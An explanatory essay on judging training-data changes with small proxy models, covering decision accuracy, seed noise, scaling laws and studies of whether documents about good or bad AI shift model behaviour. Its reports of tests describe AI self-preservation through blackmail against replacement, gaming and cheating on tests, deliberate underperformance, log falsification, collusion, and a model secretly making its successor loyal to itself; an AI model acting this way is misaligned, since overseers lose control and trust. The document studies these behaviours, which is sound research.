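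A change to a reward is even harder to assess this way, because there is no dataset to screen before the run. Fine-tuning results are an imperfect substitute. When Hunter and colleagues taught the same traits by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning, the side effects of the two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.42.

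## Small training runs that compare data by capability

The established way to judge a change to a pretraining corpus is to try it on a smaller model. A developer trains a small proxy model on each data recipe, keeps everything else the same, and runs the same tests on every proxy. The developer then uses the recipe that produced the best-scoring proxy in the large run.

The proxies will score far below the target model, but that doesn't matter as long as the recipes come out in the same order. Decision accuracy measures how often they do:

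decision accuracy = (pairs of recipes that proxies and target models rank in the same order) / (all pairs)

Suppose three recipes rank A, B, C on the proxy models and A, C, B on the target models. The two rankings differ only in the order of B and C, so they match on two of the three pairs and decision accuracy is 2/3. Guessing would get half the pairs right on average.

Researchers mostly use this method to find out which data makes a model more capable, for example at answering exam questions. Their findings also matter for interventions with other aims, because a small training run that tests honesty has the same problems with noise, training settings and scale.

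### DataDecide

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive public test. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 data recipes, some of which differed only in the threshold of a filter or the proportions of a mix. They trained every combination with three different seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random starting weights and the order of its training text. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 processor-hours to train, which would cost $1.6 million at the $2 an hour used in the Olmo 3 estimate.

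The team scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and treated the average of the three largest models as the true result for each recipe. Models with 150 million parameters correctly ranked about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 recipes. This measure, decision accuracy, counts every wrong pair equally, although confusing two nearly identical recipes does little harm. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute rises with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run uses about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

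Developers can also train proxies of several sizes on each recipe and extrapolate. They fit a curve called a scaling law, which relates the loss L to the training compute C:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

Here A and α describe how the loss falls, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A second curve converts loss into benchmark accuracy. In principle, this method can predict that a recipe will start behind another and later overtake it, which a ranking at one size cannot do. But Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of the method, and none made better decisions than ranking models of a single size with the same compute. The recipes' trends often crossed, but it was hard to distinguish real crossings from noise.

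Results also differed widely among the ten benchmarks being averaged. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, proxies ranked recipes consistently well with 100,000 times less compute than the target models. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, only partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter target models ranked recipes noticeably better than chance.

### Why probabilities work better than right answers

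Small models get most hard questions wrong whichever recipe they train on, so accuracy can miss differences between recipes that show up in the probability of the correct answer. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a small model trained on recipe A gives the correct one a probability of 0.10, while a small model trained on recipe B gives it 0.20. If both models give one of the wrong answers 0.40, both get the question wrong and accuracy shows no difference. Accuracy changes only when the correct answer becomes more likely than the most likely wrong answer, but the probability of the correct answer can rise gradually long before that.

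When Magnusson and colleagues scored the proxies by the average probability of the correct answer, decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose from about chance to 80%. Several benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target's compute. Decision accuracy did not improve on two mathematics benchmarks. For proxies close to the target's size, plain accuracy was usually the better predictor.

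A proxy model can be informative even when it performs poorly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that some small models did no better than random guessing on two benchmarks, yet their losses correlated across training sets with those of a much larger model.

More detailed measures can further reduce the compute needed. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models solutions written by experts (often stronger models) and recorded how well the models predicted each token. One such measure gives extra weight to rare words, where a good prediction is more informative about the model. Their best measure ranked the DataDecide recipes as well as direct testing did, with roughly 10,000 times less compute. They had 80 measures to choose from, so a developer who had to pick one in advance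 might do worse.

### Noise between runs

One recipe can outscore another by chance, because models trained on the same recipe get different scores if their seeds differ. In DataDecide, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some recipes, even at 1 billion parameters.

Let *d* be the true difference between two recipes, *s* the standard deviation between seeds, and *n* the number of runs per recipe. The measured difference varies around *d* with a standard deviation of *s*√(2/*n*). If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of ranking the recipes correctly is

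Φ( *d* / (*s*√(2/*n*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose both *d* and *s* are 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy. With one run per recipe, *z* is 0.71 and the chance is 76%. With three runs it is 89%.

The table also covers a smaller difference, and a case in which the order reverses between the small and the large models.

| Runs per recipe | True difference 0.01 | True difference 0.002 | Difference 0.01, but the order reverses at scale |
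|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 56% | 24% |
| 3 | 89% | 60% | 11% |
| 10 | 99% | 67% | 1% |

Reaching 95% takes 6 runs per recipe for a difference of 0.01, but about 135 for a difference of 0.002, which makes subtle interventions hard to test. The charity's 10,000 stories, for example, would barely change scores on a general benchmark, so a developer would do better to measure loss on similar stories, where any effect should be larger.

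DataDecide found that benchmarks were easier to predict when scores varied little between seeds, as on MMLU, or when the recipes' scores were far apart, as on ARC Easy. Changing the measure can therefore improve a comparison with less compute than adding runs.

If the ranking of data recipes reverses at scale, extra small runs only make the developer more confident in the wrong recipe. The model's size or the way the developer trains it can cause this reversal.

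### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. Researchers usually train all their proxies at the same rate, even though the best rate depends on the data and whoever trains the large model will normally tune it for the chosen recipe.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a small change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version of DCLM with more repetitive text removed. At one common learning rate, models trained on the original did better in loss and on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, models trained on the stricter version did better on both measures. The team repeated each run with three seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

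A single training step shows how this can happen. Training moves the weights by −η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the training text rises fastest. The resulting change in the loss on held-out text is approximately

Δℓ_val ≈ −η*a* + (η²/2)*b*

with *a* = ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ and *b* = ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the held-out loss. The number *a* is large when a step that helps on the training text also helps on the held-out text. The number *b* measures curvature, which determines how quickly a longer step stops helping. For a very small η, the η² term hardly counts, and the recipe with the larger *a* wins. At higher rates, the curvature can reverse the order.

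In an invented example, recipe A has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 6, and recipe B has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 2. At η = 0.01, A lowers the held-out loss by 0.0097 and B by 0.0089, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.070 and B by 0.080. The order changes at η = 0.05.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a tiny learning rate, generally between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. They tested this on 23 recipes that differed in their sources, filters and deduplication, and tuned the large models separately for each recipe. Training the proxies at a tiny rate instead of the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴ raised the rank correlation between 125-million-parameter proxies and tuned 1-billion-parameter models above 0.95. The paper gives the tiny rate for this result as 10⁻⁶ in one place and 10⁻⁵ in another. This matters little in practice, because both rates are in the recommended range, and correlations with another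 large model were above 0.92 for rates below 10⁻⁴, compared with below 0.75 at standard rates.

The one-step explanation also has direct support. The team added up *a* over the first 2,000 steps of each proxy's training. This total predicted the ranking of the tuned large models with a correlation of about 0.88, even at learning rates where the correlation for the proxies' actual losses was below 0.4. Tiny learning rates also reduced the variation between seeds, and the ranking settled early, with the correlation already above 0.95 after about 27% of a run.

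A model trained at such a low learning rate learns very slowly, so researchers can use it to find which text resembles the held-out text, but it is poorly suited to tests that need a competent model. The team also trained on each document only once and mostly judged recipes by loss on one collection of text.

This work also raises a problem for DataDecide, which used the same settings for every recipe at a given model size, including the largest. Its 80% figure measures how well small models predict large models that nobody has tuned for their data. The figure could differ if a developer tunes the large run.

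### Which rankings survive an increase in size

Khaddaj and colleagues trained models on ten datasets and compared their losses on six sets of test text. The losses of 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of 760-million-parameter models, although the small ones used 175 times less compute. For 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less compute, the correlation was weaker on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA but remained high on the other four.

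Some of these datasets came from entirely different sources, and such large differences make a high correlation easier to get. Choosing between more similar data seems to require larger proxies. When the team used proxies to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to shrink once a proxy had only a quarter of the large model's compute. Text selected with the smallest proxies was still much better than randomly selected text.

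A small model may identify the best recipes but put them in the wrong order. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked seven fine-tuning recipes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and again on a 7-billion-parameter one. The top five recipes were the same on both models, but the order matched for only seven of the ten pairs among them. The two best recipes swapped places, which hardly matters because their scores were almost equal, but the third fell to fifth. A developer can guard against such errors by testing the best few recipes on a larger model instead of relying on the small model's top choice.

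A data recipe's advantage can also disappear in larger models. *AutoData* (2026) used a small proxy to search for good ways of selecting pretraining text. The resulting recipes beat the standard data in models with 8 to 20 layers, but performed about the same as it at 24 layers.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, offer a way to track such changes. They compare the loss on two kinds of text and fit the ratio G as a function of training compute F:

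G(F) = γF^Δβ

The constant γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ determines whether it narrows or widens. In this form, G is the loss on the text of interest divided by the loss on a baseline, so a negative Δβ means that the loss on that text is falling relative to the baseline loss.

The team trained 255 models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. On one corpus, loss at the bottom of that range was about 29% higher on humanities questions than on science and engineering questions, but the gap fell below 5% by the top. Among varieties of English, the gap between Canadian and American English narrowed slightly with each tenfold increase in compute but did not close, while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind. Singaporean English started behind Nigerian English on that corpus and overtook it at about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so a developer who checked only small models would have directed extra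 data to Singaporean English when Nigerian English needed it more at larger scale.

The same formula can describe two recipes tested on the same text. Suppose recipe A's loss starts 2% higher than recipe B's, and Δβ is −0.005. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of A's loss to B's by 10^−0.005, or 0.989. Recipe A catches up after log₁₀(1.02) / 0.005 = 1.7 tenfold increases, or about 50 times the compute. That is slightly more than the increase in compute from 150 million to 1 billion parameters in DataDecide, so B would still be slightly better at 1 billion parameters, but A would be better in much larger models.

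Held and colleagues also measured how likely models were to choose answers that matched risky behaviour. The probability rose with compute for answers about self-improvement, influence and self-replication, but mostly stayed flat or fell for answers about scheming and resisting correction. All the probabilities were between roughly 49% and 53%, so the trends are weak evidence about how a finished assistant would act.

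### Tuning and the limits of extrapolation

Many researchers have found scaling laws unreliable when they fit them to small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame much of this on poorly tuned hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They could not fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

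Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A difference between two small models may therefore reflect how well the settings suited each recipe. Trying more settings on small models is practical, since a single run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

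Extrapolating far beyond the small runs is risky even when they are well tuned. The team fitted the same law several times to separate samples of small runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their estimates of E, the loss that no amount of compute can remove, differed widely. Small models' losses are so far above E that they provide little information about its value.

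For example, suppose the loss is 3.0 at one compute budget and 2.4 at 100 times that budget. Curves with E = 1.8 and E = 2.0 can both pass exactly through these two points. Halfway between the points on a logarithmic scale, the curves differ by only 0.016, which noise could easily hide. At 10,000 times the larger budget, they predict losses of 1.95 and 2.06. If these were the fitted curves for two equally good recipes, the developer would wrongly conclude that one was clearly better.

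Lourie and colleagues met this difficulty when they compared two versions of a model's architecture. The version that was behind appeared to overtake the other eventually if each had its own E, but never did if both had the same E. They trusted the comparison near the data and chose the version that was ahead there.

They recommend their method for changes to the model and say that comparing data probably needs other techniques. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities at the same loss, so a lower loss means a better model. That doesn't hold when the data changes. Marin found that extra scholarly text lowered the loss on similar text without raising task scores.

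Developers could avoid the link by extrapolating benchmark scores directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this with models of up to 17 billion parameters. If Q is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, their law is

−log Q = A / C^α

It predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than the runs used for fitting, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. Predicting loss first and converting it to accuracy did worse because the two steps' errors compounded. This is good evidence that benchmark scores can follow a regular trend, but an error of 2 points is too large for choosing between recipes that differ by 1 point, unless the errors for both recipes are similar.

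### What large developers do

Wang and colleagues say that data teams at leading AI companies routinely use small proxy models. Few companies describe the process in detail, but Microsoft AI does in *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a reasoning model. The company trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size and checks whether a change still helps as compute grows. It prefers measuring loss on private test text to counting right answers, partly because small formatting differences can distort the answers. To choose the data mix, it trained several thousand models with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any given token).

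These experiments did not always predict what happened at larger scale. For an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI compared a data mix that was about half code with one that emphasised science and mathematics. In small models, the science-heavy mix had the lower loss on science and engineering text, as intended. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix, using about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model had the lower loss on the same text early on, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through and finished ahead.

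The company suspects two science sources that made up 11.8% of one mix and 0.3% of the other. They were high quality but had more near-duplicates and less variety than the company's other data. A small model trained briefly might benefit from such material, while a larger model trained for longer would soon have little left to learn from it. The company offers this as a hypothesis and does not report a run without those sources.

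It now pays more attention to how a mix's performance changes with scale. Where the large run will repeat a source several times, the ladder experiments use a smaller sample of that source so that the proxies repeat it too. To choose the final mix, it trained a few of the best candidates with about 2.8 times more compute than in the earlier search, and the same mix performed best. This is some evidence that the result holds over a small increase in compute, but the final run was much larger.

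The final model has 34.7 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D formula gives 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about 9,000 times the compute of the largest run in DataDecide. Some of DataDecide's proxies predicted results across a 10,000-fold gap in compute, so small runs can still be useful at that distance. But the largest models they predicted had 1 billion parameters, and the reversal at Microsoft appeared only in models many times larger.

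## Small training runs that test behaviour and values

Developers can also use small proxy models to test whether a change to the data affects how a model behaves, but the results are harder to interpret than exam scores. A small model cannot run a simulated business for a year, so researchers mostly ask it what it would do in a given situation. Its answer may not match what it actually does.

Tice and colleagues' experiment is a good example to study because they trained their main models from scratch and released the models, documents and questions.

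### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Much of the training text about AI describes AI going wrong, from films about killer robots to research papers on deceptive models. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that this text makes models behave worse. A model would learn from it how an AI is likely to act, then act that way when a developer later instructs it to be an AI assistant. If so, documents about well-behaved AIs should make models behave better.

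Tice and colleagues tested both predictions with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data:

- The first model trained on ordinary text.
- The second trained on text without most discussion of AI. The blocklist caught any document with a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills".
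- The third trained on ordinary text plus about 1% negative documents, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts badly.
- The fourth trained on ordinary text plus about 1% positive documents, in which the AI acts well.

A full run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which the team priced at $35,000. The synthetic documents cost much less, at roughly $500 per billion tokens.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. For each article question, the team generated about 2,800 positive and 2,800 negative documents, in forms such as news reports, lectures and science fiction. It generated none for the textbook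 questions, so these could show whether an effect extended to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| With negative documents | 51% | 40% |
| With positive documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The positive documents had almost as large an effect on the textbook questions as on the article questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The negative documents made no difference on the textbook questions.

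Random guessing would produce 50% bad choices. The first model's 45% is close to that, and this model was also influenced more than the others by the order of the options. It may have been answering partly at random, in which case 45% overstates how strongly ordinary web text inclines a model to misbehave. The 9% is too far from 50% to be explained by guessing.

### When the documents arrive, and what post-training does

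The team also trained models that received the synthetic documents only late in training. Some models were trained on them only during midtraining. Others were trained on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic. Both groups were trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth or less of the amount used for the models with documents throughout training.

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 260,000 preference pairs. The table covers the article questions, and its last column is for models prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

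| Documents | When the model met them | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 34% |
| Positive | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Positive | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Positive | Extra stage at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Negative | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Negative | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Negative | Extra stage at the end | 74% | 43% |

The late negative documents provide better evidence for the hypothesis than the original negative run. They raised the rate of bad choices far above 50%, including on the textbook questions, and the effect partly persisted after post-training. A developer can also test late documents on an existing model without paying for a new pretraining run.

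The exception is the model that trained on negative documents throughout, which ended up making fewer bad choices than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the same kind of document can make the finished assistant better or worse depending on when the model trains on it.

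Scores before post-training therefore predict some differences after it better than others. The team tested 11 models, including some that combined filtering with positive documents. Of the 55 possible pairs, 45 (82%) kept their order after post-training, but most of those compare a model that had positive documents with one that didn't. Among the six models with positive documents, only 7 of the 15 pairs kept their order, about what guessing would achieve. A developer could have used the early scores to decide whether to add positive documents, but not when to add them.

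Post-training can also undo some of the benefit. When tested without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents throughout made bad choices 9% of the time before post-training and 13% after. The team thinks this happened because its safety post-training data dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, while the questions were about deception and seeking power.

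Further training on harmless material did not bring the old behaviour back. After the team fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, the models still made bad choices about as often as they had right after post-training. In an earlier, shorter test, some models had seemed to drift back towards their rates before post-training, but this pattern disappeared with more data.

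Training on the positive documents somewhat reduced capability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 45% for the model trained on them throughout, compared with 49% for the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues call the reduction minimal, but scores on two of the benchmarks, ARC Easy and PIQA, fell by 11 points each. The models given the documents late in training lost about 2 points on average.

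A developer with a better training recipe might gain less from the documents. The team gave the same questions to OLMo 2 and its successor Olmo 3, in versions of about the same size. With the same prompt and no training on such documents, the two models made bad choices 8% and 13% of the time, though they had much more training of other kinds.

### Weak points in the design

The team trained one model per condition. The error bars cover eight versions of each question (four wordings, each with the options in both orders), so they show how much a model's answers depend on wording and option order, but not how much the result would change after retraining with a different seed.

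If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 percentage points, which is a guess, the gap between two single runs would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points. The 36-point benefit of the positive documents is five times that, so it is almost certainly real. The 14-point benefit of filtering is twice that, so it is probably real. The 6-point harm from negative documents could easily be noise, and so could the surprising 13-point improvement after post-training, in which case it would need no explanation.

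The model without added documents has a further problem as a baseline for the models with documents throughout, because its pretraining came from an earlier project and used text in a different order. The models with late documents avoid this problem because they started from the same pretrained weights as the baseline.

The documents also closely resemble the test, because the team wrote them from the article questions. A model could therefore learn from thousands of texts what an AI does in nearly the situation a question describes. The textbook questions guard against this only partly, because the same model wrote both sets of questions on the same broad subjects and in the same two-option format, which every model had practised in midtraining.

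The results for fiction suggest that this resemblance matters. Tice and colleagues added two kinds of fiction to the training data: novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did much worse than the targeted documents. Much of the text in fiction describes scenery and other characters, and the low-stakes plots have little in common with questions about escaping human control. This is discouraging for the charity with 10,000 stories about an AI that admits its mistakes. The stories might still affect how a model handles its own mistakes, but this test probably wouldn't detect that.

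A model's choice between two options is a leading indicator of its conduct, but nobody has shown that it is a surrogate for it. The good options were obvious to GPT-5.2, which picked the bad option less than 1% of the time when prompted to behave well and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The questions therefore measure what the team intended, but a model could recognise the good option and still not act on it.

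Some evidence suggests that the answers relate to other behaviour. When the team fine-tuned its models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about sport, the models misbehaved broadly and picked the bad option much more often. The positive documents gave no consistent protection against this kind of fine-tuning. After training on risky financial advice, one model that had learned from positive documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

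*Shallow Beliefs* found a similar gap between what a model said and what it did. The documents that failed to prevent misalignment still changed what the model said about reward hacking, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, so someone who had only interviewed the model would have expected the documents to work.

### Documents about animal welfare

A test of general good behaviour is hard to interpret because ordinary post-training also aims to produce such behaviour. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose a value that developers rarely train for. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write about 2,500 memos, research abstracts and news articles that presented concern for animals as part of competent work and as a natural trait of AI assistants. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these documents and another on questions and answers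 about animals, such as how organic farms treat yaks.

The test, ANIMA, has 26 open-ended questions. A typical one asks for ways to move a colony of foxes out of a city park. A language model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it offers alternatives that do less harm. After the first test, both copies trained on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary examples since | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
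|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The last gap is not statistically significant. Much of the documents' effect wore off in the first 2,500 examples, when the score fell by 29 points. The rest of the gap closed over the next 2,500 examples because the other model improved by 10 points, while the document model improved by 4.

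Examples unrelated to animals can raise the score because ANIMA also rewards skill at answering questions. In a separate test, such examples raised the original pretrained Llama's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%. The documents may therefore still have had some effect even though the gap disappeared.

The team's other comparison is more informative. It trained one model on 2,700 documents about animal welfare and another on documents about urban density, produced in the same way. After further training on about 5,000 ordinary examples, the animal-welfare model scored 55.7% and the urban-density model 44.8%. The animal documents still had an 11-point effect compared with neutral documents, after roughly the amount of ordinary training that had eliminated their lead over questions and answers. They also raised scores on a short test of compassion for people, although they never mentioned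 people.

The main comparison, 77% against 40%, is weak evidence on whether documents are a better format than questions and answers. The document model learned from 5.12 million tokens about animal welfare, 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million, partly because the other model trained only on the answers. The team acknowledges this. It repeated the test 30 times on each model, so the scores are precise for those two models, but a second training run might have given different scores. Nobody has yet checked the grading model against human experts.

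Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that the effects in Tice and colleagues' experiment survived post-training better than those in their own. They suggest that the order of training matters, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. The amount of data could also explain the difference, since Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens for the models that were given the documents throughout training.

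### Which writing features shift a model

People who write for future models want to know how to write, as well as how much. Brazilek and Dunn (2026, *Assert, don't describe*) tested ten features of writing about animals. For each feature, they prepared 100 pairs of passages, each about 140 characters long, that differed only in that feature. In one pair, a worker finds a "trembling, frightened" animal in a ventilation shaft in one passage and a "motionless" one in the other. For each feature, they fine-tuned one model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it. They repeated this with five seeds on each of two base models, for a total of 200 training runs.

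The test had 50 questions about animals, each with two prepared answers that used nearly the same vocabulary but reached different conclusions. The score is

preference = (average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer) − (the same for the other answer)

Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.77. With natural logarithms, this means that it gave each token of the pro-animal answer about e^0.77, or 2.2, times the probability it gave each token of the other answer, on a geometric average. These are some of its scores after fine-tuning:

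| Feature | Passages with it | Passages without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary ("cruelty", "duty") | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Certainty | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Emotion words | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Concrete sensory detail | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Hedging ("possibly", "may") | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that writers should assert a position instead of describing a scene. Scores were higher when the writing had any of seven features, including moral vocabulary and emotion words, and lower when it had hedging or sensory detail. Writing in the first person made no significant difference.

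But passages with emotion words also lowered the model's score, from 0.77 to 0.66. Only four of the ten pairs produced any Llama model that scored above the original. Someone who compared only the two columns would advise advocates to use emotion words, even though publishing nothing would have left this model with a higher score.

Training a small model on any 100 short, similar texts might weaken its existing preferences, so the content of these passages may not be the cause. The study has no passages on an unrelated subject to check this. Mistral 7B, the larger model, lost less. For seven of the ten features, training on the passages left its score at or above the original 0.59.

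Nine of the ten features had effects in the same direction on both models, but the sizes of the effects differed. Certainty had the largest effect on Llama, at 0.19, but an insignificant effect of 0.01 on Mistral. Testing ten features also makes it more likely that at least one effect will appear significant by chance. With a significance threshold ten times stricter to allow for this, at 0.005, all nine of Llama's significant effects remain, but only three of Mistral's six.

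In an earlier version of the study, Brazilek and Dunn measured each model's loss on questions about animal welfare, and moral vocabulary and hedging appeared to have strong effects. But the passages with moral words contained more of the words used in the questions. When they rewrote the pairs of passages to share nearly all their vocabulary, the differences almost disappeared. A lower loss on similar text may therefore only mean that a model has picked up the documents' vocabulary.

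### Controls for a behavioural experiment

A team planning its own experiment can avoid most of these problems with a few controls:

- Train one model on neutral documents of equal volume, and leave another without any added documents. The same language model should write the neutral documents in the same formats. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave one template to three different models, the resulting ANIMA scores ranged from 37% to 47%, nearly as wide a gap as the one between animal and urban documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* shows why neutral documents matter, because in its chat tests positive and negative documents both did at least as well as no documents.
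- Repeat every condition with several seeds, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between training runs. Asking one model the same questions again doesn't replace this.
- Test in formats that the documents and training data do not use. If the documents describe choices between two options, the test should include open conversation and small tasks in which the model has to act. People who have not seen the documents should write some of the questions.
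- Use several doses. Tice and colleagues' 1% is about a thousand times the largest share that the charity's stories could reach in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. An effect at 1% says little about such a small dose unless the team also tests 0.1% and 0.01% and sees how quickly it shrinks.
- Give every model identical post-training, and test before and after it. It is worth repeating this with a second post-training recipe, since *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on whether such effects survive different kinds of post-training as mixed.

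These controls multiply the number of runs, which is expensive if each run starts from scratch but affordable if the documents are added at the end. In Tice and colleagues' setup, the extra billion tokens and the example conversations together come to about 5 billion tokens, or 1% of a full run. That costs roughly $300 per run, or perhaps $400 with preference optimisation. The charity could test its stories and a set of neutral stories at three doses each, plus a model with neither, with three seeds for each condition. That makes 21 runs for about $8,400, a quarter of the price of training one model from scratch.

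The cheap version has two limitations. All 21 models would share the same pretraining, so differences between seeds would reflect only the noise from the later stages. The charity's stories would also be added after that pretraining, whereas in a real model's training they would be scattered through the web corpus. This timing may matter, because in the one experiment that compared early and late negative documents, the finished models moved in opposite directions. The charity could use the cheap runs to decide whether the stories are promising, then pay for a few full runs at the dose it expects to reach.

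## Whether behavioural results carry over to larger, fully trained models

Commercial models are larger than the ones the charity could afford to test, and they go through much more post-training, including long runs of reinforcement learning. People also use them for conversation and work rather than to choose between two prepared answers. Any of these differences could make an effect disappear. OpenAI checked for this by training a model of commercial size on the documents that Tice and colleagues had generated.

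### OpenAI's test

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of negative ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect. The finished models did about equally well on science questions and programming contests, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in behaviour.

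On the original two-choice questions, the model trained on positive documents chose the good option most often, followed by the model trained on neither kind of document and then the model trained on negative documents, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and all three models chose the good option much more often. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which the documents did not cover.

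The order did not hold in seven chat tests. One checked whether answers followed OpenAI's published rules for its models. Another had each model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations that tend to bring out deception. In five of the seven, the models trained on positive and negative documents scored about the same. The model trained on positive documents did better in a test of whether a model will blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, while the one trained on negative documents did better in a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both models scored at least as well as the model trained without these documents on every chat test.

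The last group of tests gave the models tasks in which they could secretly break rules or underperform on purpose, and programming problems they could pass only by cheating. The model trained on positive documents did best in the tests for collusion with other agents and falsification of logs, but worst in one about checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

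OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents drew the model's attention to the ways an AI can misbehave, which helped it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. It also raises the less welcome possibility that such documents make a model better at recognising tests. It has not tested either explanation. Some of the odd results on single tests may also be noise, because each condition had only one training run.

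### Why the two experiments differ

The designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic tokens | About 5 billion throughout training, or 500 million late | 340 million |
| Stage | From the start, in midtraining, or at the very end | After pretraining |
| Other text in the mix | 99%, or half in the extra stage at the end | None |
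| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety training |
| Main tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Both teams found the same order on the questions they shared. Tice and colleagues did not run OpenAI's chat and agent tests, where their models might also have shown no difference.

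The smaller gaps on the shared questions need another explanation. OpenAI's models rarely picked the bad option even without the documents, so there was less room for improvement. Post-training could also matter. Tice and colleagues included 150,000 safety examples among their conversations and 26,000 among their preference pairs, and good documents may work partly by helping a model learn from such examples. Their post-training also included multiple-choice questions, which may have kept the effect visible in that format.

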